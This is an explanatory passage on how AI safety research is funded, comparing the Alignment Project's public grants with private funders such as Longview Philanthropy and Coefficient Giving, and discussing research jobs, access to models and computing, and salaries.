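The Alignment Project could offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR (2025). If the £27 million includes those credits, £22 million is left. A postdoctoral researcher costs about £63,000 a year at the University of Toronto's rate, including 20% for overheads. The £22 million would pay for about 350 years of work, or 175 researchers for two years. Those 175 researchers would equal 29% of the technical researchers in the count, or 15% to 19% if the true total is 900 to 1,200.

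This is an upper limit, because the grants also pay for travel, software and professors' time, and many of the researchers already work in the field. Still, NSF, AISI and CIFAR have together made more than 110 known awards. That many grants could noticeably enlarge a field this small, though they would make little difference to cancer research.

The awards vary widely in how much research they fund. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany says its Alignment Project grant will pay five researchers to work full-time for two years on whether AI models can detect that they are being tested. CIFAR's first Catalyst grants would each pay for about one researcher for one year.

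### Private money has grown faster

The Alignment Project raised about three times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment in 2024, but private giving has grown a lot since then. Figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* imply that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $177 million to reducing AI risks in the first half of 2026. That is nearly five times the Alignment Project's total of about $36 million. Another funder, Macroscopic, planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, though not all of it for AI safety.

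The guide's compiler describes many of its figures as best guesses from public information, and the guide counts some money twice because funders give to each other. Much of the money also goes to policy work and training instead of research. But a single research organisation can now raise almost as much as the whole Alignment Project. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025.

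Governments are therefore unlikely to shape the field through the size of their grants alone. Their advantage is that they invite applications from strangers. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) usually finds its AI safety grants through its own research. Macroscopic does much the same and doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives. An economist with no contacts in the field would be more likely to hear about a government competition, and to get an answer.

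Private donors pay for some things that public grants exclude. Coefficient Giving funds graduate study, internships and independent study for people who want to move into work on catastrophic risks, and aims to decide within six weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund has typically given individuals and small projects between $5,000 and $200,000. A software engineer who wants to become a safety researcher should probably try one of these funders first, then apply for a public grant once she has some results.

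### Jobs

A project grant can pay a researcher's salary only until the project ends. This is a serious gap because the field seems to have more trouble finding senior researchers who can supervise others than finding keen beginners. A postdoctoral researcher who leaves after a year takes with her knowledge she could have passed on to several students.

Canada comes closest to a solution with its AI chairs, which support professors and their laboratories for longer than a Catalyst grant does. But most of the chair holders work on aspects of AI other than safety. Britain's nearest equivalent is AISI, whose annual budget is more than twice what the Alignment Project has raised in total. A government that wanted more independent experts could pay universities to create a few lectureships in AI safety and promise to support them for, say, ten years. That would bring fewer people into the field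 than short grants do, but more of them might stay.

### Access to models and computing power

Alignment Project winners don't automatically get the same access to leading models as the AI Security Institute's (AISI) own staff. AISI says winners can receive credits for using commercial models through an API, which lets their software send a model questions and collect the answers. This is enough for many experiments, including much of the ELLIS Institute's work on test awareness, but it generally doesn't let researchers look inside a company's model. AI Forge's organisers have promised university teams better access, though it isn't yet clear from the first cycle how that will work.

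Each project's share of the computing credits is also small. If AISI divided £5 million equally among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000. At India's average price of roughly £1 per hour on an AI chip, that would keep 100 chips running for about five weeks, though Amazon may well charge more. That much computing is plenty for testing a model or retraining a small one, but far too little to train a leading model.

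The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes a private alternative. Researchers can apply for any combination of grants, computing power and office space at shared centres in San Francisco and Berlin. This could suit independent researchers, who lack both colleagues and computing power. However, the institute prefers people who will take an active part in person, so the programme will not help someone who has to stay in Leeds or Nairobi.

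These shortages affect theoretical work least, and Bergemann's paper needed no large computers. OpenAI argues in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* for supporting research that "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale", which is another good reason to fund theorists.

### Salaries

University pay scales are much harder to fix with a grant. When Alignment Project applicants asked for suggested salaries, the AI Security Institute said it had no salary data from earlier grants and referred them to its general guidance on costs. None of the programmes seems to have tried to match company salaries. That would be expensive, and universities would have trouble explaining why one postdoctoral researcher earned several times as much as another.

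Pay isn't the only thing that attracts researchers, though. AISI has recruited senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It can offer them early access to models, a chance to advise ministers and a job that doesn't end with a single project.
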